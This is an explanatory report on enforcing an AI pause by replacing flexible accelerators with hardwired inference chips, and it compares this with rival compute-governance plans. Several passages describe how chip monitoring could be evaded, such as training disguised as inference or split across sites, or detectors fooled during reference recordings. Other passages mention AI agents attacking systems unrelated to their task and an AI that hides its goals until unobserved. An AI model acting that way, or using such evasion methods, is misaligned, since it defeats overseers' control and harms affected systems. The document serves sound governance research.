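# Hardwired inference chips and the enforcement of an AI pause

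## How AI models run on chips, and what a pause would have to enforce

An AI pause is a halt, by treaty or by law, to the development of more capable AI models. Most plans for a pause rely on controlling hardware, because developers train the largest models on big clusters of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Nearly all of those chips are flexible accelerators, which are programmable processors that can train new models or run existing ones. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are an example. A hardwired chip has one finished model built into its circuits and can run little else. A hardwired pause would replace flexible accelerators with hardwired chips, so that people could keep using the AI they already have but would no longer have the equipment to build more powerful AI.

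Slowing AI down became a mainstream subject in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, and also asks why an industry racing for market share should police its own speed. In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and usually the most expensive stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to a passage of Amodei's second essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining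 Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

Amodei wrote in September that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training", and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The reasons it then gives (authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, safe development is possible) mainly concern whether a pause is desirable. Feasibility depends largely on whether rival governments could check on one another. A company can delay its own training run unilaterally, but two states that distrust each other need proof that the other is complying, and the proof available depends on what the chips can do.

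### Training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, the scheme for combining those numbers with an input. The input is text that software has split into words or pieces of words, called tokens.

Inference means running the finished model. The chip turns the tokens into numbers, multiplies them by the weights of the model's first layer, and passes the results to the second layer. This continues to the last layer, which produces a probability for every token that might come next. Engineers call this the forward pass. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs another forward pass for the next token. Inference doesn't change the weights.

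Training finds the weights by repeating a cycle. It begins with a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token in a passage from the training data. Software then compares the prediction with the actual next token and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. In the backward pass, the chip works from the last layer to the first and calculates each weight's gradient, which is how much a slight change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. The weight update then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The cycle repeats with new text, over trillions of tokens in a large run. Fine-tuning and other forms of post-training, which adapt a model after pretraining, mostly use the same cycle on less data.

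The training cycle needs writable memory and fast links between chips more than inference does. The weights change at every step, so the chip must be able to overwrite them, and it must also store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. The links matter because developers split the training data among many chips. Each chip computes gradients from its own share, and the chips must pool those gradients before any of them can begin the next step. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) notes that the calculations within a step run in parallel, while the steps run one after another. Training a model with a trillion parameters therefore requires tens of thousands of GPUs that communicate as one system.

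In inference, each user's request is independent of the others, so a small group of chips can serve it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that efficient inference takes dozens to low hundreds of closely connected chips, while large-scale training takes thousands. Memory speed is more often the limit on inference. To produce each new token, the chip has to read the weights it is using and a growing store of working data about the conversation so far. Cerebras, a chip company, designed its WSE-3 around this bottleneck. The chip holds just over half as much data as Nvidia's H100 (44 gigabytes against 80) but reads it some 6,000 times faster. The WSE-3 is programmable and can train models, but Stratechery judges its chip-to-chip networking too weak to make that attractive.

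### Counting the operations

A rule of thumb estimates how much arithmetic inference and training require for a model with N parameters, which here means weights. In a forward pass, the chip multiplies each weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, so inference takes about 2N operations per token. The backward pass takes about 4N because it involves two rounds of multiplication, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One carries the error signal back to the previous layer, and the other works out the gradients. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or about 6ND for a whole run on D tokens. The estimate leaves out the weight update, which happens only once per large batch of tokens, and some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

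Published figures roughly match the rule that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. The article *How DeepSeek Did It* reports 2,448 billion training operations per token for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and the rule gives 2,430 billion. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, the rule gives 432 billion, and the published figure is 394 billion.

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N is the number of active parameters. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, activates 37 billion for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 222 billion operations per training token (the published figure is 250 billion) and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for the run. Inference on the same model takes about 74 billion operations per token,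 so the operations used to pretrain V3 could generate about 44 trillion tokens of output, three times the number in the training data.

The three-to-one ratio is small enough that a company serving a popular model needs arithmetic on the same scale as a company training one. Anyone enforcing a pause therefore can't tell from a data centre's size whether it is training models or serving them. Since inference often leaves a GPU's arithmetic units idle while they wait for data from memory, a fleet built for customers may even have arithmetic capacity to spare.

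### Four degrees of specialisation

Chips differ in how much their owners can change after manufacture. The owner of a programmable GPU, typically an H100, can change almost everything it runs, including the model's weights, its architecture and the software, and can switch the chip from inference to training or back. For example, the more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs in SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre originally did training work, Stratechery notes, and Anthropic then contracted to use all of them for inference, serving subscribers to its Claude models.

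A programmable chip tuned for inference can still be used for other work. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one called Inferentia2, alongside a training chip called Trainium. AWS's customer page shows the intended division of labour. NetoAI, which supplies software to telephone companies, fine-tuned a model on two billion tokens with Trainium and now runs it on Inferentia2. But an owner can change the weights, architecture and program on Inferentia2, as on Trainium. Manufacture fixes only the balance of arithmetic, memory and links, which determines how efficiently the chip does other work.

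An architecture-fixed chip has circuits built for one model design. Sohu, which the start-up Etched announced in 2024, is a chip for transformers, the family of designs that includes almost all current language models. Its owner can load new weights for any model of the right form but cannot use the chip for other kinds of computation. This leaves a gap in a pause, because such a chip may be useless for training and still run a forbidden model trained elsewhere.

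The hardwired chip closes most of that gap because the weights are part of the circuit. The start-up Taalas makes one such chip, the HC1, which carries the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Its owner can still adjust how much text the model takes in at once and add low-rank adapters, which are small extra sets of weights that modify the model's behaviour.

### What a pause forbids, and why compliance is hard to check

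The simplest pause would forbid training runs above some number of operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that compute suits such a rule because large runs use enough power to be detected, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of this kind, though only to place extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the estimate above, training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of that.

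A fixed threshold weakens with time, however. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year, so a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required only about 1,000 in 2024. A threshold that was low enough in the first year of a pause would have to be lowered in the second. Authorities may also need to restrict more than pretraining. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes between powers to restrict training, post-training and inference. A ban on new training does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists, so authorities must control where that model runs. They may also have to stop existing models from doing AI research without supervision.

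Under any rule, each side needs to know that the other is complying, and current law offers little help. The European threshold relies on developers' own figures for the compute they used. Scher and Thiergart, who consider an agreement between the United States and China, describe two better ways to verify compliance. An operator can show that its chips are incapable of a large training run, or that chips capable of one were used for something else. The first is much easier to inspect, but it is impossible with flexible accelerators because they can also be used for training.

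Inspectors would then have to find out how a capable chip had been used. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's description of a routine that shows why this is difficult. During the day, when demand is high, DeepSeek runs its V3 and R1 models for users on all its machines. At night it switches some of the machines to research and training. The chips are H800s, the type on which DeepSeek trained both models, and they do most of the arithmetic in the same 8-bit number format whether they are training a model or serving users. DeepSeek broke no rule by doing this, and it made sensible use of expensive equipment. But an inspector who found the machines running a chatbot at noon could not tell from that whether they would be training a model at midnight.

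One possible remedy is continuous measurement from outside. Ansari reports that classifiers using power draw, network traffic and similar signals have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. But those operators had no motive to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against people who do. Scher and Thiergart suspect that a government could disguise training as inference by running it perhaps 20 per cent slower, a slowdown any state bent on cheating would accept. It could also split the work across twenty sites of 5,000 H100s each instead of using one site with 100,000.

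Adding up declared work is also unreliable on its own. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory might use 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a developer could hide a good deal of illicit computing in the difference. Inspectors could settle most doubts by reading the code as it runs, but that would expose model weights and methods, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

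### The case for chips that cannot train

Inference-only chips would make enforcement depend again on the limits of the hardware. Scher and Thiergart include "inference-only manufacturing" among the many verification mechanisms they catalogue. It means producing chips that excel at inference but are too inefficient to be worth using for training. They rate its feasibility "Medium", meaning that it needs some technical innovation but that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply it in a year. They estimate that design and implementation would take one to four years, assuming political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates. The one-year estimate is particularly hard to believe, because elsewhere in the same work they say that developing and testing such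 chips would take at least two years, and probably more, before mass production.

Barnett and colleagues also rate inference-only hardware "Medium", which they define as needing significant effort before real-world use. Scher is an author of both works, so their agreement adds little evidence. The comparison within the later paper is more informative, because it rates security mechanisms that would monitor or restrict the use of flexible chips only "Low". Ansari's survey of twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI does not include inference-only hardware.

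Scher and Thiergart warn in their entry that the label "inference chip" does not prove that a chip can't be used for training. They name Groq's chips, AWS Inferentia and Sohu as existing products specialised for inference, and add that owners could probably use some such chips for training without much effort. As evidence, they cite *Deep Learning Training on AWS Inferentia*, a 2023 blog post in which the engineer Chaim Rand recommended training on Inferentia to save money and pointed out that Inferentia2 and the training chip Trainium share the same underlying processor core.

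Some other inference chips might pass the test without changes, because they carry out operations in a fixed order and lack those that the backward pass requires. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably keep an ordinary company from training on them, since its staff mostly obey the law and include potential whistleblowers. They are much less sure about a state, whose engineers might run the missing operations on other chips or approximate them. They say it may be "extremely difficult or effectively impossible" to make a chip that a state could not use for training, even with future training methods.

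## The case for building the pause into hardware

A hardwired chip comes closer than any other inference chip to being useless for training, because it cannot store new weights. A GPU contains general multipliers, which accept any two numbers, but a simpler circuit will do if one of the numbers never changes. To multiply by five, for example, a chip can shift a binary number two places to the left, which quadruples it, and then add the original. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a design study for hardwired chips, proposes replacing general multipliers with circuits of this kind, each built for one weight. In its design, this reduces the silicon area of a multiply-and-add unit by a factor of 4.85, but changing a weight from five to six requires making another chip.

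If nearly all the world's AI chips were hardwired, a pause would need much less policing. Today nearly all of them are flexible, and factories keep making more, so a hardwired pause has to include a transition. No single text appears to set out the whole plan, so this report reconstructs the five phases below from treaty drafts, verification research, blog posts and a forum comment. Most of the people who proposed the parts had other plans in mind, and the order of the phases and the conditions for ending them are this report's own.

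### Five phases

| Phase | What happens | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare and locate | Owners declare their flexible accelerators and keep them at registered sites | Foreign and international inspectors | Counts on site match production and sales records within an agreed margin |
| 2. Restrict | Flexible accelerators run only listed models | An international authority that approves models and issues licences | The last flexible accelerator in general use retires |
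| 3. Convert the factories | Chipmakers stop making flexible accelerators and make inference-only chips | Inspectors at chip, memory and packaging plants | No plant makes flexible accelerators |
| 4. Retire | Owners hand over, seal or destroy flexible accelerators as replacements arrive | Inspectors with the register from phase 1 | Too few remain for a forbidden training run |
| 5. Steady state | Hardwired chips do almost all AI work | Factory inspectors, and auditors at the few sites with flexible chips | Governments agree to lift the pause |

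The first phase needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart would have governments report their chips and admit inspectors, who would count the chips, check their identifying numbers and install cameras to make sure none left the building. They would rather trace chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, partly because a developer could spread a training run over many small sites. Plan A relies on similar records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents it as a wish list from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that, under the plan's proposed deal between the United States and China, chip factories, their customers and data centres would all register and accept inspections.

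In the second phase, the chips keep working but run only approved models. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an international authority could certify a job as specific as "Inference on the Llama 70B model on a DGX H100 server" and issue the code for it, and the chips would run nothing else. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of model locking in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button", combined with offline licensing, in which a chip works for a set time or amount of computing and then needs a new licence.

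A forum comment explains how such licences could resist forgery, and proposes phasing out unrestricted GPUs over a few years. Each new GPU would contain a circuit that checks certificates and a counter that advances as the chip works and cannot be reset. The regulator would use a secret key to sign a certificate for one GPU and one range of counter values, say 5,000 to 6,000, and the certificate would stop working once the counter passed 6,000. The GPU would need only the matching public key to check the signature, so an owner who took the chip apart would find nothing that helped to forge another certificate.

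The owner's most plausible workaround would be to make the GPU accept an old counter value as current, then reuse an expired certificate. To make this harder, the commenter proposes spreading redundant copies of the counter and the checking circuit across the chip. Someone might still defeat the protection on a few GPUs, but doing so on millions should be infeasible.

The commenter's scheme would replace unrestricted GPUs with locked ones. A hardwired pause would need the locks only until hardwired chips took over. The certificates also wouldn't work on existing GPUs, which lack the counter. For those, Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure processor beside the GPU, inside a box that destroys the GPU if anyone tampers with it. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

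One advantage of the third phase is that flexible accelerators look different from other chips. Today's AI chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips next to the processor. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a set of treaty notes on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that inspectors could use these features to tell AI chips from smartphone chips made by some of the same processes. Taalas's HC1 has no high-bandwidth memory, so if a plant that had officially converted to chips like the HC1 kept buying the memory, inspectors would have reason to ask whether it was still making flexible accelerators.

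Adapting a hardwired chip's design to a new model is fairly simple by industry standards. Taalas changes only two of the chip's roughly 100 layers, according to *AI baked into silicon*, so a chip with a new model can be ready in about two months. The authority could therefore approve a better or safer model during the pause without making chipmakers redesign the whole chip.

The fourth phase could borrow its method of collecting chips from *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, which proposes that governments buy out the companies involved and pay people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. The hardwired pause doesn't share the essay's goal, which is to remove the chips and the factories without replacing either. Sealing the chips is a milder option than destroying them. Scher and Thiergart note that a chip without power can't train anything,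 and that inspectors can check a shutdown from a site's power draw. Unlike destroyed chips, sealed chips could start up again if governments lifted the pause, or if one of them broke it.

By the fifth phase, ordinary computers might matter more. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model (one of the most capable models) would take about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would have governments cap it or manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects the redesign, after which "there would be no taxes or limits at all". The redesign would apply the principle of the hardwired pause on a smaller scale, because governments don't need to ration chips that can't train AI.

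### What inspectors could stop doing

The main argument for hardwired chips is that they would replace continuous supervision with an inspection at the factory. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how inspectors might supervise flexible chips. They could limit the links between machines to 100 kilobits per second, recompute the machines' outputs to check that they came from the declared model, and wipe the machines' memory so that no partly trained model survived. But hidden messages might still make up more than 1 per cent of the traffic that passed the recomputation check, and the wipes would have to erase more than 99.99 per cent of a server rack's memory, which may be impractical.

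Measures like these have to work for as long as the pause lasts, in buildings whose owners may want them to fail. If they fail, the owner has a working GPU. A hardwired chip has no general-purpose multipliers or writable weights, so breaking into it would not give the owner a GPU. A government that wanted to train a model would have to find flexible chips elsewhere.

Inspecting chips before sale is already part of American policy. Astral Codex Ten reports that January 2026 rules, part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, require chipmakers to send their chips to an outside laboratory to confirm that they perform no better than reported. Testing for an inability to train would be harder than testing for speed, because the laboratory would have to anticipate what a clever owner might try. Hardwired chips would be easier to test than other inference chips, because each has a single purpose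 and the laboratory could compare its circuits with the approved design.

The same inspection would help to control inference, which Barnett and colleagues want governments to be able to restrict as well as training. Scher and Thiergart point out that this is hard on flexible chips because monitors must track every running copy of a model, and a thief can easily duplicate a file of weights. A hardwired chip can't run the stolen file. Hardwired chips also can't be copied like software, so factory records would give an upper limit on the number of copies of the model that such chips could run.

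Developers might welcome hardwiring because it could protect their models from copying. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes it as the most radical of three ways to do this. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates that extracting a model from its proposed chip would cost an attacker 25 times as much as extracting one from ordinary software storage. A state could probably afford that, but it would then need a flexible accelerator to modify the stolen model.

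### Few factories and a shrinking stock

A plan that depends on factory inspections works only if the factories are few and hard to hide, as they are now. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors in AI chips, according to If Anyone Builds It. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, probably at only two or three plants. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce the supply chain, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, also from If Anyone Builds It.

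Advocates of controlling hardware disagree about whether data centres are as easy to find as chip factories. *We need a hardware moratorium now* says that a data centre is easy to hide and a chip factory is hard to hide. *If Anyone Builds It* is more optimistic about finding large data centres, because of the power they use. It calculates that 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel generators inside a mountain would need about one tanker truck of fuel a day. The hardwired pause depends less on the answer than most plans do. It needs an accurate count of data centres early on, but if the factories have really converted, a site that inspectors miss can't replace its flexible chips when they wear out, which typically happens within a few years.

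Retiring the declared accelerators would also reduce the computing power a government could divert. Suppose the declared chips have the computing power of 10 million Nvidia H100s, and inspectors can't account for 2 per cent of the work those chips do. A government could then secretly use the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. If nine-tenths of the chips were retired and inspectors still couldn't account for 2 per cent of the work, that figure would fall to 20,000, and a secret training run of a given size would take ten times as long. The unexplained share should also fall, because inspectors would have fewer chips to watch.

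The forum commenter adds that the phase-out would leave less unaccounted-for computing power for experiments as well as for the final training run. Researchers usually test new methods on small models before using them on a large one, so a shortage of flexible chips would slow the search for methods that need fewer chips.

### Why people might put up with it for longer

A pause that switched AI off would cause losses from the first day. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this about emergency chip shutdowns, since AI could by then be producing a great deal of economic value or supporting critical services. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop dangerous advances "while preserving access to current, beneficial AI applications". The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It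 would likewise allow factories to keep making AI chips, under monitoring, because those chips could be beneficial. The notes include a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proves infeasible.

Hardwired chips could help a pause last by keeping those benefits available. Governments would have to defend the pause year after year against voters, companies and their own temptation to cheat. People who lose a useful tool will press for its return, but they have less to complain about if they keep the tool and miss out only on a better one that nobody has built. This is an argument from incentives, and no AI pause has yet tested it. It applies least to companies whose value depends on selling the next model.

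Hardwired chips might let countries without an AI industry run public services on AI without depending on a foreign cloud provider, an independence they lack today. *AI baked into silicon* describes a hypothetical country that buys a million chips carrying a model adapted to its language and culture. The seller would not be handing over general computing power that the buyer could use for military models. Such an offer could persuade governments to join a pause they would otherwise see as an attempt by the leading AI powers to preserve their lead.

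The benefits would decline as the chips age, however. The maker of a hardwired chip can't recall the model or correct a dangerous flaw in it, so *AI baked into silicon* recommends thorough safety testing before manufacture. It also argues that hardwiring probably doesn't make sense for the best models while new ones appear every six months or so, because the chips would be out of date too soon. A pause would weaken that objection, because a chip that can run only today's model stays useful for longer if nobody may train a better one.

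### What the case takes for granted

The case depends on several factual claims. The first is that inference-only chips are of little use for building better models, even indirectly. But a hardwired model can still write code or produce training data for use on flexible chips elsewhere, and the HC1's adapters let its owner adjust the model somewhat.

Engineers must also be able to hardwire models that people will accept in place of the ones they use now. The HC1 carries 8 billion parameters, which Taalas compressed to three or six bits each, with some loss of quality. DeepSeek-V3 has 84 times as many parameters. Factories would have to produce enough hardwired chips to replace the accelerators in use. Until then, governments would have to keep to the list of permitted models even though they still had flexible chips.

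The claims about concealment are that inspectors can find nearly all the flexible accelerators and that nobody can build an advanced chip factory in secret.

Finally, the computing power needed to train a dangerous model must not fall faster than the stock of flexible chips. The forum commenter thinks better methods have raised efficiency only modestly, perhaps tenfold since researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and that most of the ingredients were already known then. But at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and Thiergart cite, retiring nine-tenths of the world's flexible accelerators would offset only about two years of progress.

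## Rival views: monitor flexible chips, remove them, or doubt that chip control can work

The AI Futures Project and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, have plans for slowing AI that would keep flexible accelerators running under supervision. Two essays from early 2026 instead propose destroying the chips or no longer making them. Others doubt that governments can control AI by controlling chips.

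### Keeping flexible chips under supervision

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a year-by-year scenario, which it calls "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI smarter than people in every way, and nobody builds it until 2040. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move those chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side can send auditors. Astral Codex Ten reports that the planners expect to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that the monitoring equipment is one or two years from being ready. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that the first equipment would cost less than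 $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

The training pause lasts only until the early 2030s, when the governments let companies train stronger models again under a capability ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Those systems then spend several years working out how to make superintelligence safe.

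This schedule requires two kinds of checking, which Lui (2026) distinguishes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*. Inference-only verification confirms that monitored chips do nothing but run permitted models. Training verification, which is arguably harder, confirms that a training run stays within agreed limits. Plan A starts with inference-only verification and adds training verification later. A hardwired pause would need training verification only at the few sites that kept flexible chips.

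Kokotajlo wants to keep so many flexible chips because the safety problem is difficult. An AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended might behave well in every test and act on its own goals only when nobody could stop it. Developers can't count on finding and fixing faults one by one, so they may have to halt several times and restart training with a different architecture. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish this work in a decade, but thinks that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, working at a hundred times human speed, plausibly could in a few years. Creating those AI researchers would require training better models than today's.

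Plan A and the hardwired pause differ most over the use of AIs in safety research. In a hardwired pause, safety researchers could use the remaining flexible chips to study a model's internal calculations, or to change its weights and observe the effects, but they could not train large numbers of expert AIs to work with them. Plan A would provide those AIs and accept the risk that they are untrustworthy. It would confine them to data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and have AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A. Plan A puts the chance of its own adoption, in this or a similar form, at 5 to 20 per cent.

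Supporters of Plan A also doubt that a long pause would survive. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START and New START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before the last limits expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. On this view, if agreements tend to collapse, governments should use the time a pause gives them to solve the problem.

But a collapse could do more damage under Plan A than under a hardwired pause. Companies would keep building data centres while the deal held, and Kokotajlo says a resumed race might have ten or even a hundred times the computing power it would have had without the deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this could cause a fast and dangerous leap in capabilities, even if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented one. The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured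 compute destruction", an arrangement to destroy the data centres built since the deal began if it breaks down. Each government would have to accept the loss of its own data centres during a crisis, when it would most want to keep them. Data centres with hardwired chips would be less dangerous to leave standing, because nobody could switch the chips to training.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Unlike Plan A, the agreement sets no date for superintelligence. Its proposed halt would last until developers could proceed safely, potentially for decades.

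The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones alone. The upper limit is low by current standards, since pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as many operations. Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would locate existing chips, and owners would consolidate them in monitored facilities, with a cap on the size of any cluster outside. Monitors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. An executive council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit other powerful states.

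Better algorithms would weaken the limits, so the draft also restricts research towards superintelligence and enforces this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and makes companies publish their research, on the theory that they will spend less on discoveries their rivals can use for free. A hardwired pause implies no policy on research and would need to adopt one from another proposal.

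MIRI's team and the AI Futures Project both value rules that governments can revise. The thresholds in MIRI's draft can change after it takes effect, so the council could lower them as algorithms improved. The ceiling in the AI Futures Project's Plan A could rise faster if safety research went well. But with hardwired chips, permitting a better model would mean manufacturing and installing new chips.

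The freedom to revise rules is useful only if somebody can decide on the revisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in great detail how to make computing visible to governments but contains no decision procedures. MIRI's draft at least names a council, but two rival powers would sit on it, and either might block a tighter limit that hurt its own companies. The slowness of hardwired chips would then be an advantage, because a deadlocked council would leave the pause in place.

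### What supervision requires

Some proposals build supervision into the accelerator. In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a tamper-resistant second processor checks the accelerator's work against rules, such as a limit on the number of training operations. Both governments can examine the second processor's design. They can also load new rules once they agree on them, so the same chip could later enforce a stricter limit.

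An embedded off-switch is simpler. The chip stops working if the regulator stops signing permissions for it. These resemble the forum commenter's GPU certificates, but each one answers a new random number from the chip, so an owner can't reuse an old one. Plan A would eventually give both the United States and China the power to halt the chips this way, with cruder switches until the technology was ready. But an off-switch doesn't show what the chip has been doing, so the regulator needs other evidence before deciding to use it.

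These circuits are meant for new chips, which undercuts one advantage of supervising flexible accelerators, that governments could start with existing ones. If the most secure forms of supervision require a new generation of chips, governments can adopt them only as fast as factories can replace the old generation, and they could consider hardwired replacements instead.

Equipment outside the chip avoids the wait. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one such system, which records traffic from network cables and recomputes a random sample to check that a data centre is running only permitted models. Inspectors could also measure electricity use. Ansari's figure of 95 per cent accuracy came from operators who were not hiding anything, but *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) has since tested five ways of disguising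 training. Kimpson clamped a current sensor around a GPU's supply and fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

This is strong evidence that a monitor can detect training from a GPU's power supply, at least for the disguises Kimpson tried. But if the operator secretly runs training while the inspector is making the reference recording, the monitor can later miss the same training. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate a site with 100,000 separately monitored GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need some way to combine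 the signals before acting on them.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic way for a company to commit to a model and then prove that a given answer came from it. The paper suggests that such proofs could help to verify compliance with pacing rules. They don't show that the data centre did nothing else, however, so inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the computing power.

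Supporters of supervision are fairly candid that it isn't ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special verification hardware. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that the new tools would let them reopen. A hardwired pause would face the same problem in its early years.

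### Making companies serve customers

*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published about a month after its Plan A, proposes a policy the United States could adopt alone. It responds to an open letter in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked for government help in pacing AI development. The policy would require each company to devote a minimum share of its computing power to inference for outside customers. A minimum of 100 per cent would amount to a pause, because the company would have to leave idle any chips its customers didn't need.

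The proposal treats a full pause as a stopgap. Its longer-term example reserves 70 per cent for outside inference and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of all work done with the 25 per cent. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and give its competitors the benefit. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work, which would make it less relevant. The safety share would start at about 5 per cent and rise if the work proved useful for safety without speeding up capabilities too much.

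Outside inference can also help a company build its next model. The company could sell inference to a friendly firm, which would generate training data and sell it back. The proposal therefore forbids companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Even at 100 per cent, companies might stockpile generated data before the rule took effect, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient. Several of these loopholes would remain if customers' requests ran on hardwired chips.

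IFP, a think tank, suggests a conditional version of the same shift. Policymakers would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, incentives would move computing power and staff towards inference and new applications, or towards research on how to make further AI research safer.

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose an inference quota with essentially no preparation, which is a clear advantage. Enforcement would rely on auditors with the access of privileged employees and on severe penalties for cheating. Foreign competition limits how long the quota could last. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, while MIRI's draft gives around six months. The longer estimate assumes that much of China's progress comes from copying American models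 and algorithms, so China would slow down too.

A quota restricts how companies use flexible accelerators but does not change the accelerators, so a new administration could end it at once. Hardwired chips would make the same division of labour much harder to reverse. A quota could move chips into serving customers until hardwired replacements arrived. The AI Futures Project would instead use the time to prepare for an international agreement that allowed some training to continue.

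### Removing the chips or stopping production

Krueger's *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, from April 2026, proposes removing AI chips and the factories that make them while the supply chain is still concentrated, as an alternative to either letting AI companies do as they please or having governments spy on everyone. If dangerous AI becomes steadily cheaper to build, governments may drift into mass surveillance. If a disaster surprises them, they may bomb data centres and start a world war. Krueger hopes to avoid both outcomes. Consumers would lose about a decade of progress in AI hardware, but phones and laptops have improved little recently, so they would mainly give up AI.

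*We need a hardware moratorium now*, from February 2026, bases its argument on the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones range from about three to 15 months. However good the leading companies' safeguards are, someone can therefore get similar capabilities without them after that delay. The essay concludes that governments must limit the hardware people could use to train dangerous models, and do so soon, because the economy depends more on AI investment every year.

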